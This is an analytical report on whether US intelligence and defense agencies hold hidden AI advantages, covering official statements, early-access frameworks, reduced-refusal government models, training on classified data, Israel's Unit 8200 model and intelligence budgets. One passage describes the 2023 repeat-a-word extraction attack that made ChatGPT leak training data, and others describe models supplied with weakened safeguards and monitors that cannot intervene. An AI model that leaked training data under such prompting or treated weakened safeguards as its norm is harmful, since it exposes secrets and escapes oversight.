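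He expected shocking jumps in ability by about 2025 or 2026, when AI would outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving and bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. Frightening demonstrations would follow, such as models that could hack critical systems on their own, and perhaps the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the American companies. By 2026 or 2027, officials would be asking whether they needed a new Manhattan Project. The leading companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the companies might end up with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

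Aschenbrenner argued that only a government could protect model weights from foreign spies, and that no private chief executive should control something so powerful. But he expected the government to act slowly. In his account of the Manhattan Project, Fermi waited months for his first research funding, which was only $6,000, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for most of 1941.

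Some of what he described has happened, but the companies have not merged and there is no public sign of the secure site. The administration moved in almost the opposite direction in February 2026, when it blacklisted Anthropic from federal contracts over the company's limits on military use. Meanwhile, the government has become more involved in the companies' own models. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes secret work on safety measures between the White House and the companies, and lawmakers who attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The companies still build the models in this arrangement.

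Aschenbrenner's forecast hasn't failed yet, since its window runs to the end of 2028. It is some evidence about the present because he had worked at a leading company, wanted the state to take over, and wrote as though the takeover had barely started. He thought the government would need the companies' own researchers to carry it out. But he had no special knowledge of what agencies were doing in secret. Beall, who had worked in the Pentagon, also treated a national project as a future possibility. He said in May 2025 that a "Manhattan-scale project" might become necessary, and that many people in Washington either didn't know AGI could arrive soon or doubted it.

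### How far to trust official statements

A senior official can sincerely deny that a program exists because nobody has told them about it. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project when he was vice president in early 1945. He learned its purpose only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. Agencies still divide their most sensitive work into compartments, and a top-secret clearance doesn't give access to all of them.

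Other officials know about a program and feel bound to hide it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," then added, "Not wittingly." Three months later, the first of Snowden's documents showed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Clapper apologized for what he called a "clearly erroneous" answer. Lying to Congress is a crime even when the witness is not under oath, but prosecutors never charged him.

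Officials may also want money or support, and an agency that says it is falling behind has a better case for a larger budget.

For these reasons, an official's routine remark that the companies are ahead is only weak evidence against a secret program. Suppose officials would make the remark nine times out of ten if there were no program, and seven times out of ten if there were one, because most of them wouldn't know about it and the rest would be covering for it. Hearing the remark once would then lower the odds of a program by about 22%, and hearing a second official repeat the same public line would lower them hardly any further.

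A statement deserves more weight if the speaker would face consequences for making it falsely, or would rather not have made it. Sworn testimony is more credible because the witness risks prosecution for perjury, and opposing lawyers may have documents that contradict it. None of the officials quoted on who built frontier AI was under oath. Embarrassing admissions are also more credible, because officials seldom invent evidence of their own failures.

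Buchanan was well placed to hear about a large program because he helped create the controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and a secret frontier program would have needed huge numbers of the same chips. He had also left office by the time of both interviews, so he had no budget to defend. But he would still have had to protect any secrets he knew, and he told ChinaTalk that he had never worked in the Defense Department or the intelligence community. His statements are some evidence that no program with 100,000 chips exists, but very little evidence that there is no small research team. The 2024 memorandum is weaker evidence than it might seem, since he worked on it and the administration put the more sensitive matters in a classified annex.

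Michael's "way behind" remark mostly embarrasses his predecessors, and he made it at an investors' conference, to people whose companies he wanted to attract to defense work. Washington Technology's *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reports his admission that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor." That admission is better evidence because it revealed a real weakness to adversaries. When the hosts of All-In asked him about a rumored secret weapon, he said he couldn't talk about it, and he could have given the same answer about AI.

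A court has released emails between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which are useful because neither man was writing for the public. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, found that the two men were arguing over the limits on how the military could use Claude. Michael would have had much less reason to spend months on that argument if he had known of an equally good government-owned model.

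The best evidence is what the department has done. Hegseth's 30-day rule makes speed of delivery a main criterion for buying models, which would be an expensive way to maintain a cover story. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it also had good reason to bring out any comparable model of its own. Instead it began moving its classified work to other companies' models. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the department was poised in September to finish by October, but in late October Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. The department is therefore very unlikely to have a frontier model of its own for general military use. A model that only a few hundred people may know about is harder to rule out, because its owners might keep it hidden even when the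 rest of the military needed a replacement. Hegseth's strategy also has a classified annex listing special initiatives that the public can't see.

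## The case that agencies gain a hidden advantage through special access

An agency could have abilities that the public lacks without having its own frontier model. It could get a company's model before anyone else, or get a version that refuses fewer requests. It could also train a model further on secret data, or connect one to tools and databases that outsiders can't use.

### Early access and the June 2026 order

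President Trump created a formal channel for early access in an executive order on June 2, 2026. Much of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending government networks, hospitals and banks against hackers. Its section on frontier models gave officials, including the NSA's director, 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting White House officials and CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, among others.

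The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days are counted back from the planned release to partners, the government's lead over the public could be much longer if the public release comes later.

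Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require licensing or approval of new models. A developer can legally decline to take part and publish its model anyway. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The administration does have other ways to pressure a company, such as the export controls that caused the NSA to temporarily lose Mythos 5.

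The text does not give agencies a right to use these models in their own operations. It makes access subject to confidentiality, security, intellectual-property and "use" requirements, so a developer could insist that the government only test the model.

Officials finished the framework by August 1 but did not publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies that attended a White House briefing a few days later agreed to the arrangement afterward, and that the public did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October.

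Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log who did. It also reports that officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, not early versions. If companies follow that advice, the framework won't give agencies the internal models that companies use for months before release.

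The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending it to open-weight models. An agency loses little from the exemption, because it can download an open-weight model as soon as everyone else can.

Nobody has shown publicly that the new program is running. In August, Kosiba said the NSA wanted access to all the models and added, "we're going to take advantage of that". But Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the program was fully operational or that any company had supplied a model through it.

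But some federal employees were using unreleased models well before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the new framework was expected to resemble these evaluations.

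This is good evidence that the government sometimes has access to models the public can't use. It is weaker evidence of an operational advantage, because testing whether a model can break into a practice network is different from using it against a foreign government.

A month's lead is small by most measures, equal to only about 14% more training compute at the recent rate of growth. But a new ability sometimes arrives suddenly with a single model, and a short lead could be especially valuable in hacking. An agency could spend the month looking for flaws in foreign software and keep the ones it found. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret software exploits in 2017 and estimated that they stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years. New ones would probably not last as long, because software makers now use AI to look for the same flaws.

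Mythos gives a rough idea of how long an advantage from the model itself can last. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, after briefing senior officials, and later gave government partners access. An agency with Mythos in April may have had an exceptional capability, but it was much less unusual by August, when OpenAI and other developers had introduced models with similar abilities.

### Versions that refuse less

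Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, in June 2025. The Pentagon had already been using them for about three months. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says the models refuse less than its ordinary models when given classified information, and better understand intelligence and defense documents, languages and dialects important to national security, and cybersecurity data. The company said it had put them through the same safety testing as its other models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that they can run in top-secret environments.

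Far more became public when Anthropic sued the government in March 2026. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a "custom fine-tuned version" of Claude for classified networks that is less likely to refuse work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Anthropic was suing to keep its government business and had reason to stress how helpful it had been, but the main facts about Claude Gov were undisputed by August, when a federal judge ruled in the company's favor.

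That ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes how the safeguards differed. Software around the commercial Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave each request a risk score but couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon's platforms also permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic did keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which caused its break with the Pentagon. But these limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

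The ruling also describes a government customer that had trouble without a special version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. For an agency that studies dangerous germs, a model that refuses fewer questions is more useful even if it is no more intelligent.

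Claude Gov's known advantages over the public Claude models of the time were narrow, and nothing in the announcement or the court record suggests that it was better at general reasoning.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it would offer some custom models for national security. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses records from a lawsuit by The Intercept to show that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". That does not necessarily mean the military got one. In February 2026 the Pentagon was still pressing the leading companies to put models on classified networks with fewer restrictions, according to *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, a Reuters report carried by Kyiv Post. By September, Vincent was describing the first deployments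 of "military-tuned" frontier models.

The value of fewer refusals depends on the task. An officer who wants a supply report summarized gains nothing, because the public version would do it too, but an agency that wants a working exploit may gain a great deal, as the tests of Astra without its safeguards showed. An agency's lead over skilled outsiders may last only months, however, because they can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

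### Training on secrets

A model can use a secret document in two ways. It can read the document while answering a question, which need not leave any trace in the model after the session ends. Or it can learn from the document in training, which changes the weights and affects every later answer. American agencies had let models read classified data but not learn from it.

In 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, the training would take place in secure environments, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need a security clearance to see it. The Pentagon wanted to experiment with unclassified data first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that these versions would be separate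 from the ones other customers use. MIT Technology Review's report relies on an unnamed defense official and describes a plan, so it doesn't show that any company has trained such a model.

Such a model might learn to read military abbreviations, recognize equipment in poor images, or follow a rare dialect. It might also connect facts across millions of reports, more than any one analyst could read.

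That last ability worries people who protect secrets, because it would undermine the way agencies compartmentalize them. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares data for AI, gives the example of an analyst working on Iraq. She should not see spies' reports on Chinese military technology, but if a model had learned from those reports, she could ask it for the spies' real names. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond said. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the problem a catch-22, since a model that has learned enough to be useful has also learned too much.

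Teaching the model to refuse such questions is not a reliable solution. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce other text, some of it copied from its training data, and they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. OpenAI blocked that trick, but an agency would have to worry about new ones, including from disloyal employees.

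An agency could train a separate model for each compartment. This would keep the secrets apart, but each model would learn from less data, and none of them could connect information from different compartments. The agency would also have to maintain many models and retrain them all whenever it switched to a newer base model.

The more common solution is retrieval-augmented generation. The agency puts its documents in a searchable library and doesn't change the model's weights. When an analyst asks a question, software searches only the documents she is cleared to see and gives the relevant passages to the model, which uses them to write an answer. Afterward the system can delete the question and the answer. German reports that 14,000 teams in 27 government agencies subscribed to one such product, Ask Sage.

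Retrieval works well for looking up facts, such as how many warships are in the Persian Gulf. It does little to help a model that can't understand a dialect, and it can miss a pattern spread over a million documents when the search returns only twenty. Training on the secret data has a clear advantage for those tasks.

Agencies can also connect a model to their own data and tools. Working as an agent, the model could search a store of intercepted calls, run the agency's own hacking software and then decide what to try next. The combination might be far more capable than anything the public has, even if the model is standard. This advantage can outlast any particular model, because the agency can switch to a newer one and keep its data and tools.

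### The model that Unit 8200 trained

At least one intelligence agency has secretly trained its own language model. In March 2025, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in The Guardian that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency and rough equivalent of the NSA, had built a model resembling ChatGPT and trained it on intercepted Palestinian communications. The Guardian conducted the investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call.

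Unit 8200 became interested in language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI turned down the unit's request to run a model inside its offline systems. Existing models were poorly suited to the unit's work because they had learned Arabic mostly from formal writing, while the people it was listening to spoke Palestinian and Lebanese dialects on the phone. Few transcripts of such conversations exist on the internet, but the unit had huge numbers of them.

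Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, described the project at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. He said the team had tried to collect all the Arabic data the Israeli state had ever had, and that it needed "psychotic amounts". The collection came to around 100 billion words. Three former officials confirmed to the reporters that the model existed.

The unit got much of its expertise from the reserves. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel called up hundreds of thousands of people, including some who knew how to build language models from their civilian jobs. According to the investigation, these reservists came from companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which trains its own models, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during their reserve duty.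 Google said its employees' work as reservists had no connection to the company.

The model was meant to let intelligence officers ask questions about people under surveillance and get answers drawn from enormous amounts of intercepted material. The unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the reporters couldn't establish whether officers had begun to use it. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch warned that such a model is a "guessing machine" whose guesses could incriminate people.

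The model was probably far behind the frontier at anything except its specialty. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in July 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A hundred billion Arabic words might make 200 billion tokens, about 75 times fewer. The investigation did not give the model's size. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights), so a model with 70 billion parameters that went through the data once would have needed about 8 × 10²² FLOP, some 450 times less than the largest version of Llama 3.1. A thousand H100 chips could do that in two or three days.

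This helps explain how Unit 8200 could hide the hardware, but it had more trouble keeping people quiet. One participant discussed the project at a conference while the unit was still training the model, and former officials talked to reporters a few months later. Unit 8200 also had an unusual recruiting advantage, because Israel can order engineers from private companies back into military service. The US government may want something somewhat similar. In a directive on June 5, 2026, Trump ordered officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government.

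Unit 8200's model was unusually ambitious for a narrow agency-built system, which does one job with data the agency controls. Lavender, another Israeli system, was more typical. Abraham reported in 2024 that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence officers told him that the military accepted the system after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. The military denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, Lavender had life-or-death consequences and the public knew nothing about it, but it did not need a frontier model.

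A narrow system can lose its lead suddenly when a general model becomes good enough at the same job. The NSA had spent years building speech-to-text systems when OpenAI released Whisper, a free model trained on 680,000 hours of audio in many languages, in 2022. Anyone with a decent graphics card could then transcribe recorded calls and search them by keyword. Much of the basic ability is now widely available, though the NSA may still do better on rare dialects and bad phone lines.

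### Models that arrive late

Most people who work with classified information seem to have worse AI than the public. Trump acknowledged this in his June 5 directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise how they buy models, with the aim of "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what their employees have. GovExec (2026) reported that the directive reflected a growing view in the White House that the agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly.

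The directive replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. It tells agencies to partner closely with AI companies and to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers. They may develop AI internally when security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Trump also asked for a plan for secure AI computing facilities and ordered agencies to start sharing data and models across separate secure networks. This sharing could make AI more useful, but it also raises Raymond's concern about compartments. The directive includes a classified annex, so the public text may leave out the most sensitive arrangements.

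There are many signs of delay in the government's access to AI models. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its department-wide chatbot platform, in December 2025, and the following April it still handled only unclassified work. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August 2026, a step Vincent (2026) called "long-anticipated" in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, and federal customers got it in August.

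Security reviews on classified networks add further delays, because Anthropic can't patch a model there and has to supply a whole new one each time. If a review takes three months, newer models available by then will have been trained on about one and a half times as much compute as the military's. The delay would more than cancel out a 30-day head start. The military's model might also lack web search and other functions that need an internet connection.

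This is a strong objection to the idea that soldiers and analysts in general secretly have superior AI, but it is less convincing for a small group of specialists. The NSA has been using versions of Mythos experimentally while most of the military waits for ordinary products. The gap Trump complained about concerned the whole national security workforce, so a few hundred hackers could have an excellent, lightly restricted model without that gap closing.

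Even those specialists depend on the companies. An agency gets early access to a model because the developer agrees to it, and the developer's staff will have used the model first. The same is usually true of versions with fewer restrictions, since the company has to supply them. Such access can put an agency ahead of the public, but not ahead of the company. For example, the companies' own researchers used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December.

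Anthropic can decline to supply new models, though it can't switch off one it has already delivered to a classified network. Within a year, the old model would be well behind what any paying customer could use. The government could try to force a company to cooperate. In February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, but he did not invoke it.

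An agency's data and narrow systems depend much less on the companies' goodwill. If one supplier leaves, the agency can connect the same intercepts to another company's model or to an open-weight one. The replacement may be somewhat worse, but the agency's rivals still won't have the intercepts.

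## Whether budgets could hide a frontier program

Early access to a model and looser safeguards cost an agency almost nothing, so its budget can't show whether it has them. Training frontier models in secret, however, would cost billions of dollars a year. The US government hides what much of its intelligence and defense money buys, but it publishes several totals, which limit how large a hidden program could be.

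### How secret spending appears in public

Most American intelligence money goes to two programs. The National Intelligence Program serves the whole government and pays for the CIA and most of the NSA. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that the armed forces need in their own operations. The director of national intelligence must by law publish the national program's total every year. No law requires this for the military program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, but defense secretaries have disclosed totals going back to 2007.

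Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2025 (ODNI, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program*, 2025). The Military Intelligence Program received $30.9 billion in fiscal 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026). For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the national program (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026) and $50.0 billion for the military one (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data* lists the totals for earlier years.

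| Fiscal year | National program | Military program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, appropriated | $65.7 billion | $24.1 billion | $89.8 billion |
| 2023, appropriated | $71.7 billion | $27.9 billion | $99.6 billion |
| 2024, appropriated | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion | $106.3 billion |
| 2025, appropriated | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2026, requested | $81.9 billion | $33.6 billion | $115.5 billion |
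| 2027, requested | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

Total intelligence spending rose by $11.3 billion, or about 13%, between fiscal 2022 and 2025. Consumer prices rose by about 11% over the same period, so the agencies had only a billion or two more to spend in real terms. An agency that started a large frontier program after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would therefore have had to take the money from satellites, spies or code-breaking. Agencies can move money this way, but managers whose programs lose funding tend to complain to Congress.

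The request for 2027 leaves more room to hide a frontier program. It would give the military program $19 billion more than Congress appropriated for 2026, and the Pentagon has explained the figure only by citing the secretary's "strategic priorities". However, the president wanted much more money for almost everything military. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) quotes Trump's decision to seek $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Also, money for a fiscal year that began in October could hardly have produced a finished model by December.

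The Pentagon's main budget also contains secret money. Its published lists of research and procurement projects include lines called "Classified Programs" that give an amount but no description. In the fiscal 2023 request, the Air Force's line for classified research was about $17 billion. Similar lines for the Space Force, the Navy and the defense-wide agencies bring the total to very roughly $30 billion a year.

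These sums overlap with the intelligence totals, so adding the two would count some money twice. The Air Force's 2025 request included about $45 billion that would pass through to other organizations. Budget analysts assume much of this goes to intelligence agencies, especially the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the spy satellites.

Some members of Congress can see what the money is for. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) refers to a classified schedule that lists the amount for each activity and "has the legal status of public law". The president and both appropriations committees receive it, and any senator may read it under the committee's rules. Agencies generally can't spend money on intelligence activities that Congress has not specifically authorized.

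The defense secretary can further restrict knowledge of the most sensitive military programs by waiving the usual reports and briefing only the senior members of the defense committees. Congress may not be entirely happy with how agencies run such programs, since the same Senate bill called for two inspectors general to jointly review their management and oversight.

A program could therefore be secret from the public but known to dozens of lawmakers and their staff, or secret from nearly all of Congress as well. The second kind of secrecy would be much harder to maintain for long if the program needed a noticeable share of the budget.

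### What the Pentagon openly spends on AI

For fiscal 2025 the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, and for 2027 about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare. The later figures count a lot of hardware that the first one leaves out, so they don't show a thirtyfold increase in AI spending in two years.

In the 2026 request, the category included about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $734 million for underwater craft and $210 million for ground vehicles. It also included $1.2 billion for software, some of which lets the different machines work together.

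A drone usually carries a small model that does a few jobs, such as recognizing a vehicle or navigating when an enemy jams its satellite signal. The model has to run on a chip that fits in the drone and doesn't drain the battery. It has little in common with a general-purpose model that runs on racks of machines in a data center. Most of the Pentagon's disclosed spending on "AI and autonomy" is therefore very weak evidence of whether it is building a frontier model.

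An agency could hide a frontier program's spending in the drone budget, and the 2027 request is large enough to cover it. But Congress and the commanders who asked for drones would expect to get them for the money.

### The leaked budget for 2013

The best check on these guesses is the intelligence budget request for fiscal 2013, a top-secret document that Snowden gave to the Washington Post. The newspaper saw all 178 pages but withheld most of them at the government's request, according to The Tech's *Leaked document outlines US spending on intelligence* (2013). Outsiders therefore know how the $52.6 billion was divided among the agencies and the details of some projects, but they have never seen the complete list of projects.

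The NSA's share was $10.8 billion, about a fifth of the total, and the CIA's was the largest at $14.7 billion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* notes that CNN Money had put the NSA's budget at about $10 billion before the leak. That estimate was only 7% too low. Outsiders had been less accurate about the CIA, and its large share surprised many of them.

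The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015) reproduces pages from the leaked budget on the NSA's human language technology research, the closest thing in that budget to work on language models. The project developed software to turn speech into text, translate it, recognize handwriting and pick out names. The NSA requested $29.4 million for it and listed eight civilian positions, though contractors and a research center at Johns Hopkins University did much of the work. The request was $4.7 million lower than the previous year's budget, mostly because Congress had added a one-time $5 million to that budget.

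According to the same pages, DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, IARPA, were paying for the basic technology. The NSA's job was to adapt the results to intercepted communications, and the Johns Hopkins center concentrated on needs that commercial products did not meet. This is good evidence that the NSA was not secretly leading the field in 2012, but much weaker evidence about today, because nobody was spending large sums on language models then and the NSA may have greatly expanded this work since.

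Other research projects in the leaked documents were somewhat larger. The program that included quantum computing cost $79.7 million, and a project to weaken commercial encryption and get access to the companies that supplied it cost $254.9 million. Either could have stayed hidden indefinitely in a $10.8 billion budget if Snowden had not copied the documents.

Agencies have hidden bigger projects than these. In December 2004 Senator Jay Rockefeller and three colleagues objected to a classified program they considered wasteful. Within days, the Washington Post reported that it was a stealthy spy satellite whose projected cost had almost doubled to $9.5 billion, or perhaps one or two billion dollars a year over the time needed to develop and build it. The government had kept the details secret for a long time, but they came out soon after a few people with access to the budget began to fight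 over the cost.

The Manhattan Project is a precedent for hiding a large program in the budget. It cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. The War Department took much of this from accounts with vague names such as "Expediting Production", and waited until 1944 to tell a handful of congressional leaders about the bomb. But the war made the spending easier to hide. The project cost less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war, and lawmakers were approving enormous sums with fewer questions than they ask about intelligence budgets today.

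### What a frontier program would cost

Companies don't publish full accounts of their spending on AI research, but it can be roughly estimated from their computing capacity. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and its capacity had roughly tripled in each of the two previous years. If it grew two- to threefold again in 2026, the average over the year would be about three gigawatts. If half of that still served users, as in 2025, an agency would need the equivalent of the other half, 1.5 gigawatts, to match OpenAI's research and training.

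In 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle a reported $300 billion over about five years for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. That is roughly $13 billion a year per gigawatt, covering chips, buildings, electricity and operations. At this price, 1.5 gigawatts would cost $20 billion a year.

Staff would cost much less. Two thousand people at $1 million each, including benefits and offices, would add $2 billion. Many AI researchers earn more than that, but the program would also need plenty of ordinary engineers and guards, who earn less. Data, testing and extra security might add $1 billion, though this is mostly a guess. The total comes to $23 billion a year.

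A program that stayed a year behind the companies would be far cheaper. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so this estimate assumes the program would need a fifth of the computing power, at $4 billion. With $1 billion for 1,000 staff and $500 million for other costs, it would cost $5.5 billion a year. On the same assumption, a program two years behind would need a twenty-fifth of the computing power, at $800 million. With $500 million for 500 staff and $200 million for other costs, it would cost $1.5 billion a year.

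The comparison must also include the NSA, whose budget is no longer public. If the agency still gets about a fifth of the National Intelligence Program budget, as it did in 2013, its share of the 2025 appropriation was around $15 billion. It probably gets some military intelligence money too, so its total may be a few billion dollars higher.

| Program | Cost per year | Share of all intelligence spending ($101 billion) | Share of classified defense research (about $30 billion) | Share of the NSA's likely budget (about $15 billion) |
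|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a leading company | $23 billion | 23% | 77% | 153% |
| One year behind | $5.5 billion | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Two years behind | $1.5 billion | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |

The NSA could not pay for the first program, estimated at $23 billion, even if it stopped intercepting communications. The program would probably cost more than the whole CIA, whose budget would now be about $20 billion if its share had also stayed the same since 2013. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but even half that amount would take about three quarters of the NSA's budget.

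The Pentagon as a whole could afford a frontier program. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes a $1.07 trillion bill, and a $23 billion program would be about 2% of that. A president determined to have such a program could spread the cost over many accounts. But the classified accounts already pay for satellites, aircraft and other weapons, and the people who run those programs would notice if most of the classified research money went elsewhere. The staff of several congressional committees would also have to miss the spending or keep quiet about it.

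The cost would be harder to hide if the government bought the equipment than if it rented it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and equip. For 1.5 gigawatts, that is at least $75 billion, three quarters of a year's intelligence spending. The Pentagon normally has to budget for the full price of equipment when it orders it, so it could not spread the cost evenly over the chips' years of use. Renting from a cloud company would avoid this, but the company's managers and accountants would have to know about a very large customer.

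An agency might settle for training just one frontier model. A five-month run that draws 200 megawatts would cost about $1.1 billion at Oracle's price. At the three developers Ostrovsky compared, the final run took a quarter or less of the computing for the whole effort. If the same were true for the agency, its computing would cost at least $4.4 billion in all. A thousand staff would bring the total to about $5.5 billion, which is also the annual cost of the program that trails by one year.

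Budgets do least to rule out a secret program that trains a single frontier model. An agency could spread $5.5 billion, about 5% of a year's intelligence spending, over two years. The model might be among the best when it was finished, but it would soon fall behind. The agency would then need considerably more money for the next one, unless it had found a much more efficient way to train.

Programs that trail the companies would be even easier to pay for. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, took $5.6 million of chip time at rental prices. That figure excludes earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips, but it shows how little one run of a fairly good model can cost. Hiding $1.5 billion a year would be about as hard as hiding a major spy satellite, which the United States has done.

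The motive for such a program is less clear. An agency that spent $1.5 billion a year to stay two years behind the frontier would have models worse than the best open-weight ones, which it could download for free. It might do so anyway if it didn't trust the companies that made those models, or if it wanted to keep a team of experts in practice, but it would still be behind those companies.

Budgets can't show whether an agency has built narrow systems. If Unit 8200's model had 70 billion parameters, the chip time for its final training run would have cost less than $200,000. An agency could pay for thousands of such runs without visibly changing its published budget total.

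### What unreliable accounts can hide

One objection to all these figures is that the accounts behind them can't be trusted. Auditors could not give an opinion on the NSA's financial statements for 2024 or 2025. The Pentagon as a whole has never passed a financial audit. The Department of War Office of Inspector General (2026) found 26 material weaknesses in the department's financial controls for fiscal 2025, meaning flaws that could let large errors go unnoticed.

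The auditors issued a disclaimer of opinion, which the Department of War Office of Inspector General explains as a failure to obtain enough evidence to support any opinion. For example, an agency may be unable to prove how many spare parts it owns, what an old building is worth, or that a payment matches a particular contract. The auditors aren't necessarily accusing anyone of stealing or hiding money.

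Poor records of computer equipment could help an agency disguise what it bought. A few thousand extra chips might never appear in the right inventory, and an auditor might not be able to tell a secret project from a clerical mistake. Poor records could also help managers hide a project from their own superiors.

But bad records don't give an agency more money. Congress sets its budget, the Treasury keeps its own record of payments, and federal law forbids agencies to spend more than they have. If the NSA gets $15 billion, it can misreport how it spends the money, but it can't pay for a $23 billion program.

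People who argue that the Pentagon's books conceal vast secret programs often cite a figure of $21 trillion, which is a total of accounting adjustments rather than spending. The economist Mark Skidmore and colleagues calculated it in 2017 by adding up unsupported adjustments at the Defense Department and the housing department between 1998 and 2015. An adjustment is an entry that changes a number in the books, and accountants can enter the same money several times as they move it between accounts. The Pentagon's entire spending over those years was less than half of $21 trillion, so the figure can't represent money secretly spent.

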